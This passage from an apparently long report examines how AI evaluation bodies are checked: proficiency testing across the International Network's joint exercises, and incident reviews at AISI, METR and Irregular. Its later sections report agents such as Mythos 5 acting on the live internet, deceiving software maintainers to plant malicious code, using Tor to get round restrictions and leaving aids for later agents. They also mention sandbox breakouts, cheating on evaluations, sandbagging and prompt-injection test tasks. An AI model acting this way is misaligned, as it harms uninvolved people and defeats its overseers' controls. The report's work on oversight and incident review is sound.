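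Laboratories that measure lead in drinking water or glucose in blood make such comparisons routinely. They call it proficiency testing.

### How proficiency testing works

An organiser sends portions of the same material to several laboratories. Each measures it by its usual method and reports the result before seeing anyone else's. The organiser then compares every result with a reference value, using criteria fixed in advance. The international standard ISO/IEC 17043, *Conformity assessment* (2023), covers the competence of organisers, and another, ISO 13528, covers the statistics. Accreditation bodies can require laboratories to take part, but the main aim, according to Eurachem's *External quality assurance*, is to help laboratories monitor and improve their routine measurements.

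The usual score is:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value, and σ is the spread the organiser allows. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and at 3 or beyond the laboratory must investigate.

Suppose five institutes run the same test on one AI model, and the organiser has set X at 45 per cent and σ at 5 points.

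| Institute | Result | z with X = 45 and σ = 5 | z with the group's own mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 44% | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 45% | 0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 47% | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 62% | 3.4 | 1.7 |

Institute 5 has a z-score of 3.4 and must investigate. Its score depends heavily on σ, which should reflect how much disagreement the users of the results can tolerate. If the organiser had set σ at 10 points, the same result would have scored 1.7 and passed.

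The last column shows what happens if the organiser takes both values from the results. The outlier pulls the mean up to 48 and inflates the standard deviation to 8, so it no longer stands out. With five participants, no score calculated this way can exceed 1.8, however extreme the result. A score of 3 requires at least 11 participants, and the international network of government AI institutes has ten members. With so few participants, an organiser would do better to fix σ beforehand and set X to the median or to a value from outside the group.

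Chance also produces some bad scores. If a laboratory has no bias and its errors follow a normal distribution with spread σ, about one result in 20 will fall outside the satisfactory band. Over ten rounds it has a 37 per cent chance of at least one warning. Organisers therefore look for patterns across rounds as well as single warnings. Five scores of 1.5 in a row, none of which triggers a warning, are stronger evidence of a problem than a single score of 2.5.

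A laboratory that reports too much lead in a water sample is as wrong as one that reports too little, but in tests of what an AI model can do, the highest score may come from the best evaluator. Institute 5 may have let the model see the answers, or it may have been the only one to elicit the model's full ability. In the second case, the other four should investigate. Reading the transcripts would usually show which explanation is right.

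### Three institutes test the same model

The closest thing to a proficiency test among AI evaluation bodies took place in autumn 2024, just before the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how three members, the American, British and Singaporean institutes, tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B.

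One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American institute scored it at 96.4 per cent, the British at 94.8 and the Singaporean at 89.9. The institutes shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to limits on answer length and to how their software extracted the final answer. After the correction, Singapore's result rose to 96.2.

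Nobody calculated a z-score. If the reference value had been the average of the American and British results, 95.6, and the allowed spread two points, Singapore would have scored −2.9, just short of the level that requires investigation. With a spread of 1.5 points, it would have scored −3.8 and passed that level. The error was worth finding in either case, and it might have gone unnoticed without the comparison because 89.9 per cent is a believable score.

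A reading test, SQuAD2.0, produced a disagreement of a different kind:

| Institute | Approach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Four examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 |
| United States | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions | 82.7 |

The institutes had written different prompts to see how much the differences mattered, and the American team had spent extra time improving its own. If the median were the reference value and two points the allowed spread, the British result would score −2.1 and the American result 2.6. Both institutes would receive a warning, although neither had made a mistake. Designers of a proficiency test for AI evaluators therefore have to specify whether it checks that evaluators can carry out a fixed procedure or that they can get the most out of a model.

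In December 2024, US AISI (CAISI's predecessor) and UK AISI (2024) published a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1. The two institutes discussed methods and findings, but each ran its own tests on its own tasks. US AISI used 40 public hacking challenges. Within ten attempts, o1 solved 45 per cent of them and the best older model tested solved 35 per cent. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. On the tasks it rated suitable for a technical non-expert, o1 solved 79 per cent and the best older model 90 per cent. At the next level, apprentice, both solved 46 per cent.

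o1 looks like a better hacker than its predecessors in the American results but not in the British ones. Both could be right, because the two sets of tasks may have demanded different skills. Using different tasks let the institutes test more in a short period of access, which was probably the better choice before a release. But it means nobody can tell how much of the disagreement came from the tasks and how much from the institutes. The institutes could have found out by each running a sample of the other's challenges, starting with the 15 British ones that were already public.

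### The second exercise: ten languages

The Network's next exercise, first presented in Paris in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Nine members, not including the United States, translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and human annotators then checked its judgments.

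The judge and the humans disagreed on more than 5 per cent of responses in six of the ten languages. The highest rates were 18.9 per cent in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. Often the tested model had opened with a warning but then given harmful information, and the judge had accepted the warning at face value.

These rates are hard to compare across languages because different institutes annotated different languages. The Japanese figure could mean that the judge was poor at Japanese or that the Japanese annotators were stricter. To separate the two, several institutes would have to annotate the same responses in the same language.

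Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan repeated them in Japanese and Australia in Mandarin, to see whether the computing environment affected the results. Three times as many members took part as in the first exercise, but there was less direct comparison between institutes because most of them contributed translations and annotations to a single test.

### The third exercise: agents

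The largest exercise, published in January 2026, tested AI agents. The participants were again Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They wanted to learn how to test agents, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) states that the models' results were "not the primary focus".

Singapore led one half of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It covered English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu, with 156 tasks in each language. In some tasks, the user asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. In a third type, the request was innocent but carrying it out was risky, such as sending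 information to a contact who shares a name with someone else. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not affect real people.

The agents were a large closed model and a smaller open one. On average, human annotators passed the large model on about 46 per cent of tasks and the small one on 23 per cent. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or could not use the tools, so a low pass rate does not necessarily mean dangerous behaviour.

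The Canadian team found an example of how misleading the pass rate can be. When an innocent task contained hidden malicious instructions, both models passed more often in Farsi than in English. The team thinks the agents seemed safer in Farsi only because they were worse at following the hidden instructions, and expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they improve.

Two other models served as judges. The larger disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller on 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were usually too lenient. For example, they classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter than the humans.

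The humans passed about 35 per cent of all attempts, so a judge that failed every attempt without reading it would have disagreed with them about 35 per cent of the time. The smaller judge was probably no better in its worst languages. An evaluation body that reports how often its judge agrees with humans should also report how often such a trivial judge would have agreed with them.

The human verdicts were not entirely reliable either. Annotators disagreed about whether some tasks were malicious, and whether an agent could safely send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. Some annotators were also more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to assess.

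### Prompts, settings and bugs

The UK led the other half of the third exercise, on cyberattacks. The British, European and Australian teams ran two open models, called E and F, on 40 challenges from Cybench, which US AISI had used for o1, and 79 easier ones from InterCode. They first ran a common baseline, with ten attempts at each task. They then changed one setting at a time:

| Change | Effect |
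|---|---|
| Different instructions to the agent | No significant effect overall, although average success on InterCode fell by up to six points |
| Removing a command-line or Python tool | No significant effect overall. The agents found workarounds but used far more tokens (the units of text a model processes) |
| Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens | Almost no additional successes |
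| Making ten attempts instead of five | Little further reduction in uncertainty |
| Raising the temperature, which makes outputs more random | Model E did worse, and Model F changed little |

The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any of these settings. Other evaluators should be careful about copying the limits, since a more capable model might benefit from 5 million tokens.

The temperature result is also reported inconsistently. The detailed analysis attributes the decline to Model E, but the summary of key findings attributes it to Model F. The detailed figures support Model E, whose average score on InterCode fell by 39 per cent as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. The two models also had different restrictions on which words they could choose, which Seah and colleagues suggest made Model F less sensitive to temperature. The comparison therefore may not show a difference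 between the models themselves.

Faults in the test environment were more worrying. A search for tell-tale phrases found signs of them in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. One InterCode task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another required the agent to download a file that its virtual machine could not reach, and both models failed all ten times. The agents could have found a way round some of these faults, so the search does not show how much the faults lowered the scores. Reading the transcripts revealed the errors. Comparing the institutes' scores would not have done so, because every institute that used the same files would have lost points in the same places.

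### What changed between exercises

| | First exercise | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mathematics, reading and general knowledge | Safeguards in ten languages | Agents: fraud, leaks and cyberattacks |
| Participants | Three institutes, with advice from other members | Nine members | Nine members |
| Who ran the models | Each of the three institutes | Singapore, with repeats by Japan and Australia | Singapore for fraud and leaks; the UK, EU and Australia for cyberattacks |
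| Scoring | Automatic comparison with correct answers | One model as judge, checked by humans | Two models as judges and humans for fraud and leaks; captured flags for cyberattacks |

The Network applied several of its own lessons in the third exercise. Annotators in the second had complained that the judge's verdicts might influence them, so the organisers put those verdicts in a separate file. They also translated the instructions to the agents and judges, which made the test of other languages fairer, and recorded whether an agent's output made sense as well as whether it was safe.

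But the exercises became less like proficiency tests. In the first, three institutes measured the same thing and had to explain why their answers differed. In the third, the institutes mostly divided up the work. France tried its own instructions for the judges on a different model, and South Korea tested other temperatures and model sizes. This was an efficient way to learn about testing, but when two institutes change different things, it is hard to tell from their results which one tests better.

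### What the Network agreed in 2026

In December 2025 the Network met in San Diego and changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's February 2026 *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points members agreed on. Evaluators should set clear objectives beforehand, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check transcripts for problems, and report uncertainty. They should also match their elicitation to the purpose of the test, consider different languages, describe each evaluation separately, and write headline findings that non-specialists can understand.

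Few evaluators would object to any of these. NIST (2026) described the consensus as preliminary and said CAISI would continue to advocate for American interests in the Network.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It distinguishes scoring a model's answers from getting the model to produce them. Evaluators who want to compare models should always score the answers in the same way. Whether they should also use the same prompts depends on what they want to know, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. By this standard, all three approaches to SQuAD2.0 were legitimate, but they measured different things.

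Evaluators who follow the guidance closely may still get results that are hard to compare. As a rule of thumb, the guidance recommends tuning prompts on 70 to 80 per cent of a benchmark's questions and reporting results on the rest. If the benchmark has no official split, each evaluator makes its own. On a benchmark of 100 questions, two institutes could therefore report scores based on largely different sets of 20 to 30 questions. For a model that answers about half correctly, each score would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the two scores could easily differ by 10 points by chance alone. Evaluators in a joint exercise would need to use the same split.

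The guidance also advises evaluators to check that early results are broadly consistent with the developer's scores or other published ones, and to investigate large discrepancies. This is an informal proficiency test that a body can run at any time, and it would have caught Singapore's error. But an evaluator that looks for mistakes only when its results disagree with the developer's will correct the errors that cause the disagreement and keep the ones they share. It should therefore investigate some of the matching results as well.

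The guidance does not cover tests of agents or safeguards, studies of how much a model helps humans, or the interpretation of results. Much of AISI's most important work falls into these categories. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network will next give particular attention to agents.

Members left five larger questions open in February:

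- whether every evaluation needs a risk model
- what to prioritise when time and money are short
- how much to disclose
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test complete AI systems, not just the models inside them

Singapore has since published on systems, Canada on disclosure and France on priorities, but each gives the views of a single institute. Of these topics, disclosure matters most for proficiency testing, because participants need the same tasks. Canada favours as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive material. This includes datasets on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, the subjects on which governments most need to know whether their evaluators are competent.

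### Where the comparison breaks down

Nobody knows an AI model's true success rate under ideal elicitation, so an organiser can't score institutes against a known answer, as a chemist could by adding a measured amount of lead to a water sample. The organiser can use the median of the participants' results instead, but this rewards institutes for agreeing with each other. If four institutes make the same elicitation mistake and a fifth avoids it, the fifth gets the worst score.

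Even the right answer to a question can depend on who is marking it. In the second exercise, one prompt was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian annotators pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was legal there.

An organiser can get a true value by creating one. In the sandbagging study, researchers measured models' abilities and then trained the models to hide them. An organiser could send such a model to every institute and score each institute on how much of the hidden ability it recovered. In a test of safeguards, the organiser could plant flaws instead.

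The model being tested also has to stay the same. Developers update their models, and two companies that host the same model may run it with different limits or with its weights stored less precisely. Institutes may then get different results because the models they received were different. Open models reduce this risk because everyone can download an identical file, although a setup mistake can still weaken the model. The organiser could repeat its own test at the end of the round to check whether the model had changed.

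Shared software creates a more difficult trade-off. In the first exercise, the institutes used two testing platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. The Network now recommends established platforms like these because they reduce the errors evaluators make when building their own tools, and make results easier to repeat. But if everyone uses Inspect, a fault in it will affect every score, and comparing their results won't reveal it. METR has already moved to Inspect, so agreement between METR and AISI is somewhat weaker evidence than it would have been before. A proficiency scheme could ask at least one participant to build the test independently from a written description.

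Proficiency testing checks the evaluators, but someone still has to check the test, because evaluators can agree on results that are reliable but not valid. Competent institutes could have agreed closely on FrontierMath scores before Epoch AI corrected the benchmark's errors. Nine institutes could also agree that an agent is safer in Farsi without noticing that it is only less capable in that language.

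### Could evaluation bodies be scored?

No AI evaluation body appears to have received a formal proficiency score. None of the Network's three exercises had a reference value and an allowed spread set in advance, and none rated its participants. That was reasonable in 2024, when the institutes were new and a public ranking might have discouraged them from sharing mistakes. Singapore let the Network publish Singapore's original result beside the corrected one, but it might have refused if a bad score had threatened its funding.

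A scheme could begin with confidential scores and two rounds on the same open model. In the first round, every institute would use identical tasks, prompts and settings, so large differences would point to faults in software or scoring. In the second, the tasks would be new and each institute would try to get the best performance it could from the model. Suppose Institute 5 from the earlier example scored 45 per cent in the first round, like the others, and 62 per cent in the second. If its transcripts showed no cheating or leaked answers, the organiser should treat 62 per cent as the new reference value and ask the other institutes why they scored lower.

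The institutes could start even more cheaply by exchanging transcripts, which do not change, cost almost nothing to send, and can be marked without access to the model. The organiser could ask all ten members to mark the same 100 agent transcripts in English, without seeing one another's verdicts or a judge model's. South Korea, Japan and Australia already checked Singapore's English annotations in the third exercise. Extending this to every member would show how much of the institutes' disagreement comes from the people marking the results, before anyone pays to run the models again.

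## Reviewing how tests are run and learning from incidents

Scores and transcripts show what a model did in a test, but much less about the evaluation body's own decisions, such as who approved the model's internet access and whether anyone was watching. Such decisions came under scrutiny in July 2026, when AI agents in one of AISI's cyber tests acted against real people.

Process evaluation examines how tests are run. The reviewer asks whether staff followed the plan and, if not, why. A good reviewer also questions the plan itself, because it can be dangerous even when staff follow it exactly.

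### From the plan to a tested fix

The reviewer starts by comparing the documents that staff wrote before the test with the logs of each run. For a cyber test, the plan should specify the models, their tools and network access, which safeguards are off, and who can stop the test. The reviewer notes every departure, including harmless ones, since the same slip may do damage next time.

If something went wrong, the next step is to build a timeline showing when the problem began, when somebody noticed it, when staff stopped it and when the people affected were told. Network logs and messages from the time are better evidence than interviews, because people who know how an incident ended tend to remember the warning signs as clearer than they were.

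The reviewer then looks for the incident's causes, a step engineers call root cause analysis. *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* (Mylius, 2024) proposed applying it to AI and demonstrated a way to use language models to infer likely causes from incident reports. The work was a project for a short course, and a language model is unlikely to identify a cause that the organisation left out of its report. Most incidents have several causes. For each one, the reviewer can ask whether the incident would still have happened without that cause, and whether it would have been as serious.

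Every cause that the body can change needs a corrective action with a named owner, a deadline and a test of whether it works. If the action is to install a monitor for forbidden connections, the owner can report it complete once the monitor is running. A colleague would then verify it by attempting a forbidden connection and checking whether the alarm goes off.

### Three days and one hour

AISI's test compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Most were part of an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers. AISI has found no resulting harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its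 35 runs.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. They had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

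That was a fast response, but the agents had been taking unsanctioned actions for about three days before the alert. The Eastern Eye article *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reported that researchers "halted the exercise after around an hour", which a reader could easily take to mean that the agents were active for only an hour.

AISI was also somewhat lucky to get the alert when it did. The agent was using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the software project. If an ordinary connection had been enough, general monitoring might have taken longer to detect anything odd.

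AISI acknowledges that one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and that later agents found and used them. The ten runs were therefore not separate failures. This is a problem for the measurements as well as for security, because the later agents had help that the earlier ones lacked.

### The decisions behind the incident

AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would. It describes this as standard in its cyber testing and common among evaluators. But AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to restrict access and still applied its loosest controls to the tests designed to bring out hacking ability. A reviewer would want to know who made that exception and whether they considered allowing only approved sites. An approved list might also have failed here, since an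 agent allowed to download tools from GitHub can also submit code there unless the controls block uploads.

The risk had seemed acceptable with earlier models, and AISI admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Its own research had given it reasons to revisit it. In April, AISI's blog reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes (isolated test environments) had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite countermeasures. On 21 July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The same day, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The unsanctioned actions at AISI began four days later.

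None of these warnings predicted that an agent would try to deceive strangers, and they look clearer in hindsight. A fairer question is whether AISI had a rule that would have made someone reconsider, such as requiring fresh approval for each new model or after a serious incident elsewhere. AISI's admission suggests that it had no such rule or did not apply it.

Some tasks were also faulty. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made the challenge seem impossible to solve unless the agent exceeded its limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but some agents broke them even when they had the instructions they needed.

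A comparison of rates would show how much the faulty prompts mattered. For example, if 15 of Mythos 5's 43 runs had a faulty prompt, and six of those 15 included unsanctioned actions, compared with three of the other 28, the rates would be 40 and 11 per cent. If the lower rate had applied to all 43 runs, correct prompts would have cut the number of runs with unsanctioned actions from nine to about five, which is worthwhile but far from enough. The reviewer would have to exclude from the comparison any agent that used material left by another, since its behaviour might have had little to do with its own prompt.

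AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation live. Such a monitor could have flagged or blocked the first action, whereas general monitoring detected only a later one. Anthropic claims its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. If so, AISI could have had an adequate monitor in July. But Anthropic has an interest in saying this, and it found three incidents of its own only when it reviewed old transcripts.

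AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access) or to limit their use of the internet. It had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. They are easy to add, but they are a weak safeguard. In later experiments, AISI repeatedly edited Mythos 5's summary of its progress to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but The Indian Express reports that the model attacked just as often.

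The decision to allow internet access mattered most, because none of the 19 actions could have happened without it. Live monitoring would have ended the episode sooner, and better prompts would probably have prevented part of it.

### What AISI changed and who has checked

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before it resumed them:

- tighter control of internet access, which staff would have to justify for each evaluation
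- monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen
- a reassessment of how it designs evaluations, on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its remit.

On 1 October, AISI announced that it had made all three changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber security authority. It could then resume most of its evaluations, about nine weeks after the alert. AISI described this as the first phase of the work and said more remained to be done.

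AISI had meanwhile turned the incident into a test. On 28 September, it published an evaluation of whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out the same general type of attack in a simulation, where the model could not reach real people. Astra did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Other models can now be tested safely in the same situation, which is probably the most useful thing AISI has learned from the incident.

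AISI's announcement is good evidence that staff made the changes, but weaker evidence that the changes work. Suppose the network controls alone would stop 90 per cent of out-of-scope actions and the monitor alone would catch 80 per cent. If the two fail independently, 2 per cent of these actions will get past both. But if both rely on the same list of suspicious websites, both will miss any site that isn't on it, and the share could be close to 10 per cent. Finding this out would require testing the two together.

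On 16 October, NIST's center, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for managing incidents in training and evaluation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises them ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the American government's new term). The agencies recommend that humans and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them, and that operators plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds. They also recommend that operators confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work before restarting agents after an incident.

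The advice appeared two weeks after AISI resumed testing, so it would be unfair to use it to judge the decision to resume. AISI could still report how its new controls compare with the advice, without revealing details that would help an attacker.

The planned outside check is less advanced. AISI said in its incident report that it intended to work with METR on an independent review and that they were still discussing its scope. By 17 November, 15 weeks later, AISI's blog listed no such review, although METR might publish it on its own site. On 31 August, Anthropic also announced plans for an independent review with METR in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. METR published a review of Anthropic on 5 November, but it was about the pace of AI research, so it does not serve as the planned review.

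### A stolen key at METR

METR's two security incidents involved human attackers, not agents under test. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server that was supposed to require a Google login. A flaw in the app, which AI had largely written, silently disabled the login and exposed the server to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and prompted an agent to reveal its access key for public models. According to METR (2026), the attacker then used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks, which the model developer had given METR for free.

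METR's explanation of why nobody noticed is a good example of looking beyond the person who made the mistake. Blaming only the researcher would have left several other problems in place. METR's evaluations often use huge numbers of tokens, and staff were used to strange error messages when testing unreleased models. The internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the developer had rejected for exceeding its limits. Because the credits were free, METR had no bill to notice and no way to cap spending on the key.

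METR tightened its rules on using its credentials on outside machines, began reviewing the security of apps that researchers want to make public, reduced false alarms and added spending alerts where it could. Its security consultant, Calif, validated METR's findings and made its own assessment of the damage.

The second incident shows why fixes need testing. In May, after a tip-off that hackers were targeting it, METR took nearly all its public services offline. One of them, a tool for viewing transcripts, had a bug that could expose unpublished results, including some data from non-public models that should not have been in the database. A few days later, METR put the tool back online without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher then found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. METR believes the attackers had probed the tool but never discovered how to exploit it.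 It described both incidents as near-misses.

### One fault, several disclosures at Irregular

In a test that Irregular, the commercial tester, ran for OpenAI, staff had told the model it had no internet access, but it did. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and the model treated the real site as part of the exercise and broke into it, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. In Anthropic's three incidents, which also began in an outside company's misconfigured test environment, Anthropic's models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Irregular later said that the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed all came from the same fault in one evaluation scenario.

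Irregular most needed to compare its plan with what happened in practice. Before each run, it could have tried to open an outside web page from inside the test environment. This would have exposed the fault immediately, because the page should have been unreachable under the plan. The same check would not have helped AISI, which had planned to allow internet access and most needed someone to challenge that plan.

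The publicly disclosed failures in Irregular's tests for several customers had a single cause. This is less damning of Irregular's general competence than several separate faults would be, but more worrying for customers, because one mistake in shared infrastructure can affect all of them. SC Media's commentator therefore wants evaluators to record each test's software version and configuration, who approved it and what changed. A customer who hears about a fault months later could then find out whether it affected their own test.

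Irregular fixed the fault and notified those affected. It has since described further work on documenting its set-ups, sharing forensic evidence and rechecking its test environments. Evaluators shouldn't count on victims to report an intrusion, since two of the organisations Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed theirs until Anthropic told them.

### Indicators that these cases support

An evaluation body could use the indicators proposed below to track how well it runs its tests. No body appears to publish these indicators as a set. The table applies them to the three cases as far as the public accounts allow.

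| Indicator | AISI, July | METR, March | Irregular and its customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first harmful action to detection | About three days | Up to three weeks | Not stated; Anthropic found its cases in old transcripts |
| Time from detection to containment | Under an hour | Not stated | Not stated |
| What raised the alarm | General security monitoring | Staff noticed unexplained usage | For Anthropic, a review of past runs |
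| Past runs reviewed | All 122, plus about 40,000 earlier transcripts | Not applicable to a stolen key | More than 141,000 by Anthropic |
| Corrective actions reported complete | All three promised before resuming | Several | Fault fixed; wider work described |
| Outside check of the incident | METR review planned | Calif validated the findings | For Anthropic, METR review planned; for Irregular, not stated |

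Time to detection is the most revealing of these, but it covers only the incidents the body detects. Suppose two bodies each have ten incidents. The first notices five within an hour and never learns of the others, so its average is under an hour. The second notices five within an hour, then searches its old transcripts and finds the other five after 100 days. Its average is about 50 days, although it has done the better job. A body should therefore report incidents found by live monitoring separately from those found in later searches.

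The number of runs reviewed needs the same caution. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts by August. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a search of 40,000 transcripts would have a 43 per cent chance of finding nothing, even if it caught every incident. Finding nothing would therefore be weak evidence that AISI's past tests were any safer than Anthropic's. The share of runs reviewed is more informative than the total, particularly for the riskiest tests.

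Reviewers also need to know how good the search was. AISI used automated scanning and expert reading to examine the 122 runs. It could now run the scanner alone on the ten bad runs and see how many it flags. This test would be lenient if the scanner helped to find those runs, because any bad runs it missed might not be among the ten. The transcripts may also be unreliable. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined at OpenAI were spoofed, so reviewers should check a sample of transcripts against network logs.

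The best measure of corrective actions is the share that someone other than the action's owner has tested, reported with the date of the last test. The date matters because results can change. METR's transcript tool, for example, would have counted as safe on the day METR took it offline and unsafe a few days later.

AISI's outdated risk judgement suggests one more indicator, the number of new models tested since somebody last approved the level of risk. A count of zero would mean that staff had approved the risk again for the model they were about to test. They could have done so without much thought, so a reviewer would have to read some of the approvals.

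The number of incidents is worth recording but is a poor target, because an evaluation body can reduce it by avoiding dangerous tests or by not looking for incidents.

### A discovery and a failure

AISI wrote that the episode was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", and that it was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. In the same report, it admitted that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour and that it had lacked the monitoring to catch it sooner. Both descriptions are fair, but reviewers should judge the value of the finding separately from how well AISI ran the test.

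The case for a discovery became stronger in October, when *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the evaluation in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, and it often attacked even in situations where it had said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper found similar results in other companies' models. The behaviour was therefore not just the result of one badly configured test in July. The simulations copied an unusual situation, so it is still unknown how often the behaviour would happen in ordinary use.

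AISI responded quickly on 28 July and its public account was frank, but its safeguards beforehand were inadequate. AISI (2026) has since stated that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, a standard the July environment did not meet. In the most serious case, the attack failed because a software maintainer who had never agreed to take part in a test refused the code. AISI conceded that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

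AISI called the set-up "a controlled evaluation", but for three days it did not control the agents' contact with outsiders, which was the most important thing to control. Its later simulations showed that it could have made the discovery without involving real people. AISI might not have thought to build those simulations without the incident, which is a reason to learn from the incident but not to count it as a success.

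If evaluators don't judge what a test found separately from how it was run, a more alarming result will make a body look better. Had the agent done more damage, the discovery would have been more striking, but AISI's process would have been just as poor. It would also be a mistake to dismiss the evidence about Mythos 5 because AISI configured some prompts badly. AISI has now published a separate inquiry into the models, but the independent review of its own conduct, which matters more for judging the institute, is still outstanding.

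### Whether candour pays

An evaluation body that publishes its failures opens itself to criticism that a secretive one avoids. If publishing them seriously damages the body, others will keep their own failures private, and reviewers will lose their best evidence.

AISI does not appear to have suffered much from its incident so far. On 12 October, ten weeks after its incident report, AISI announced in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it would play a key part in delivering the Prime Minister's commitment to work towards standards for secure AI development. In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri cited AI agents hacking governments as one reason the decision to create AISI looked increasingly shrewd. Public alarm about AI agents may have helped AISI, even though AISI had an incident of its own.

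AISI lost early access to some models in September, a month after the disclosure, but there is no public evidence that the incident caused the loss. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that reports attributed the loss to a pending American review.

METR had described near-misses with limited consequences, but MSSP Alert's *AI safety organization METR reports API key theft and credit misuse* led with a "significant security incident" and the $600,000. Developers seem to have been more forgiving. Anthropic kept giving METR access to internal data until October, and both AISI and Anthropic wanted METR to review incidents of their own.

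These cases probably make disclosure look safer than it is. AISI could not easily have stayed silent, because its agents had left traces on a public website and it had to contact GitHub and the people affected. It also published after OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, when another was less shocking. METR could more easily have kept the theft of its key between itself and the developer. It did not publish until the end of August, five months after the theft, and it made minor wording changes after some AI companies had read a draft. A commercial tester such as Irregular has more to lose, because a customer can take its next contract elsewhere. There is no public information on whether any customers have done so.

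Nobody can compare these bodies with others that had similar incidents but did not disclose them. Funders and governments could reduce the advantage of staying silent by asking every evaluator the same questions each year, including how many past runs it has searched for incidents and what it found. The American agencies' practices include voluntarily reporting near-misses to the government, which would spare a small organisation bad publicity. Confidential reports are less useful to the public, though, and an evaluator could still leave out its worst near-misses.

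## How much assurance an evaluation gives

An evaluator that runs its tests well and admits its mistakes may still tell readers little about whether a company's AI is safe. A test result applies to the system tested, but readers usually want to know about the systems people use and the company behind them.

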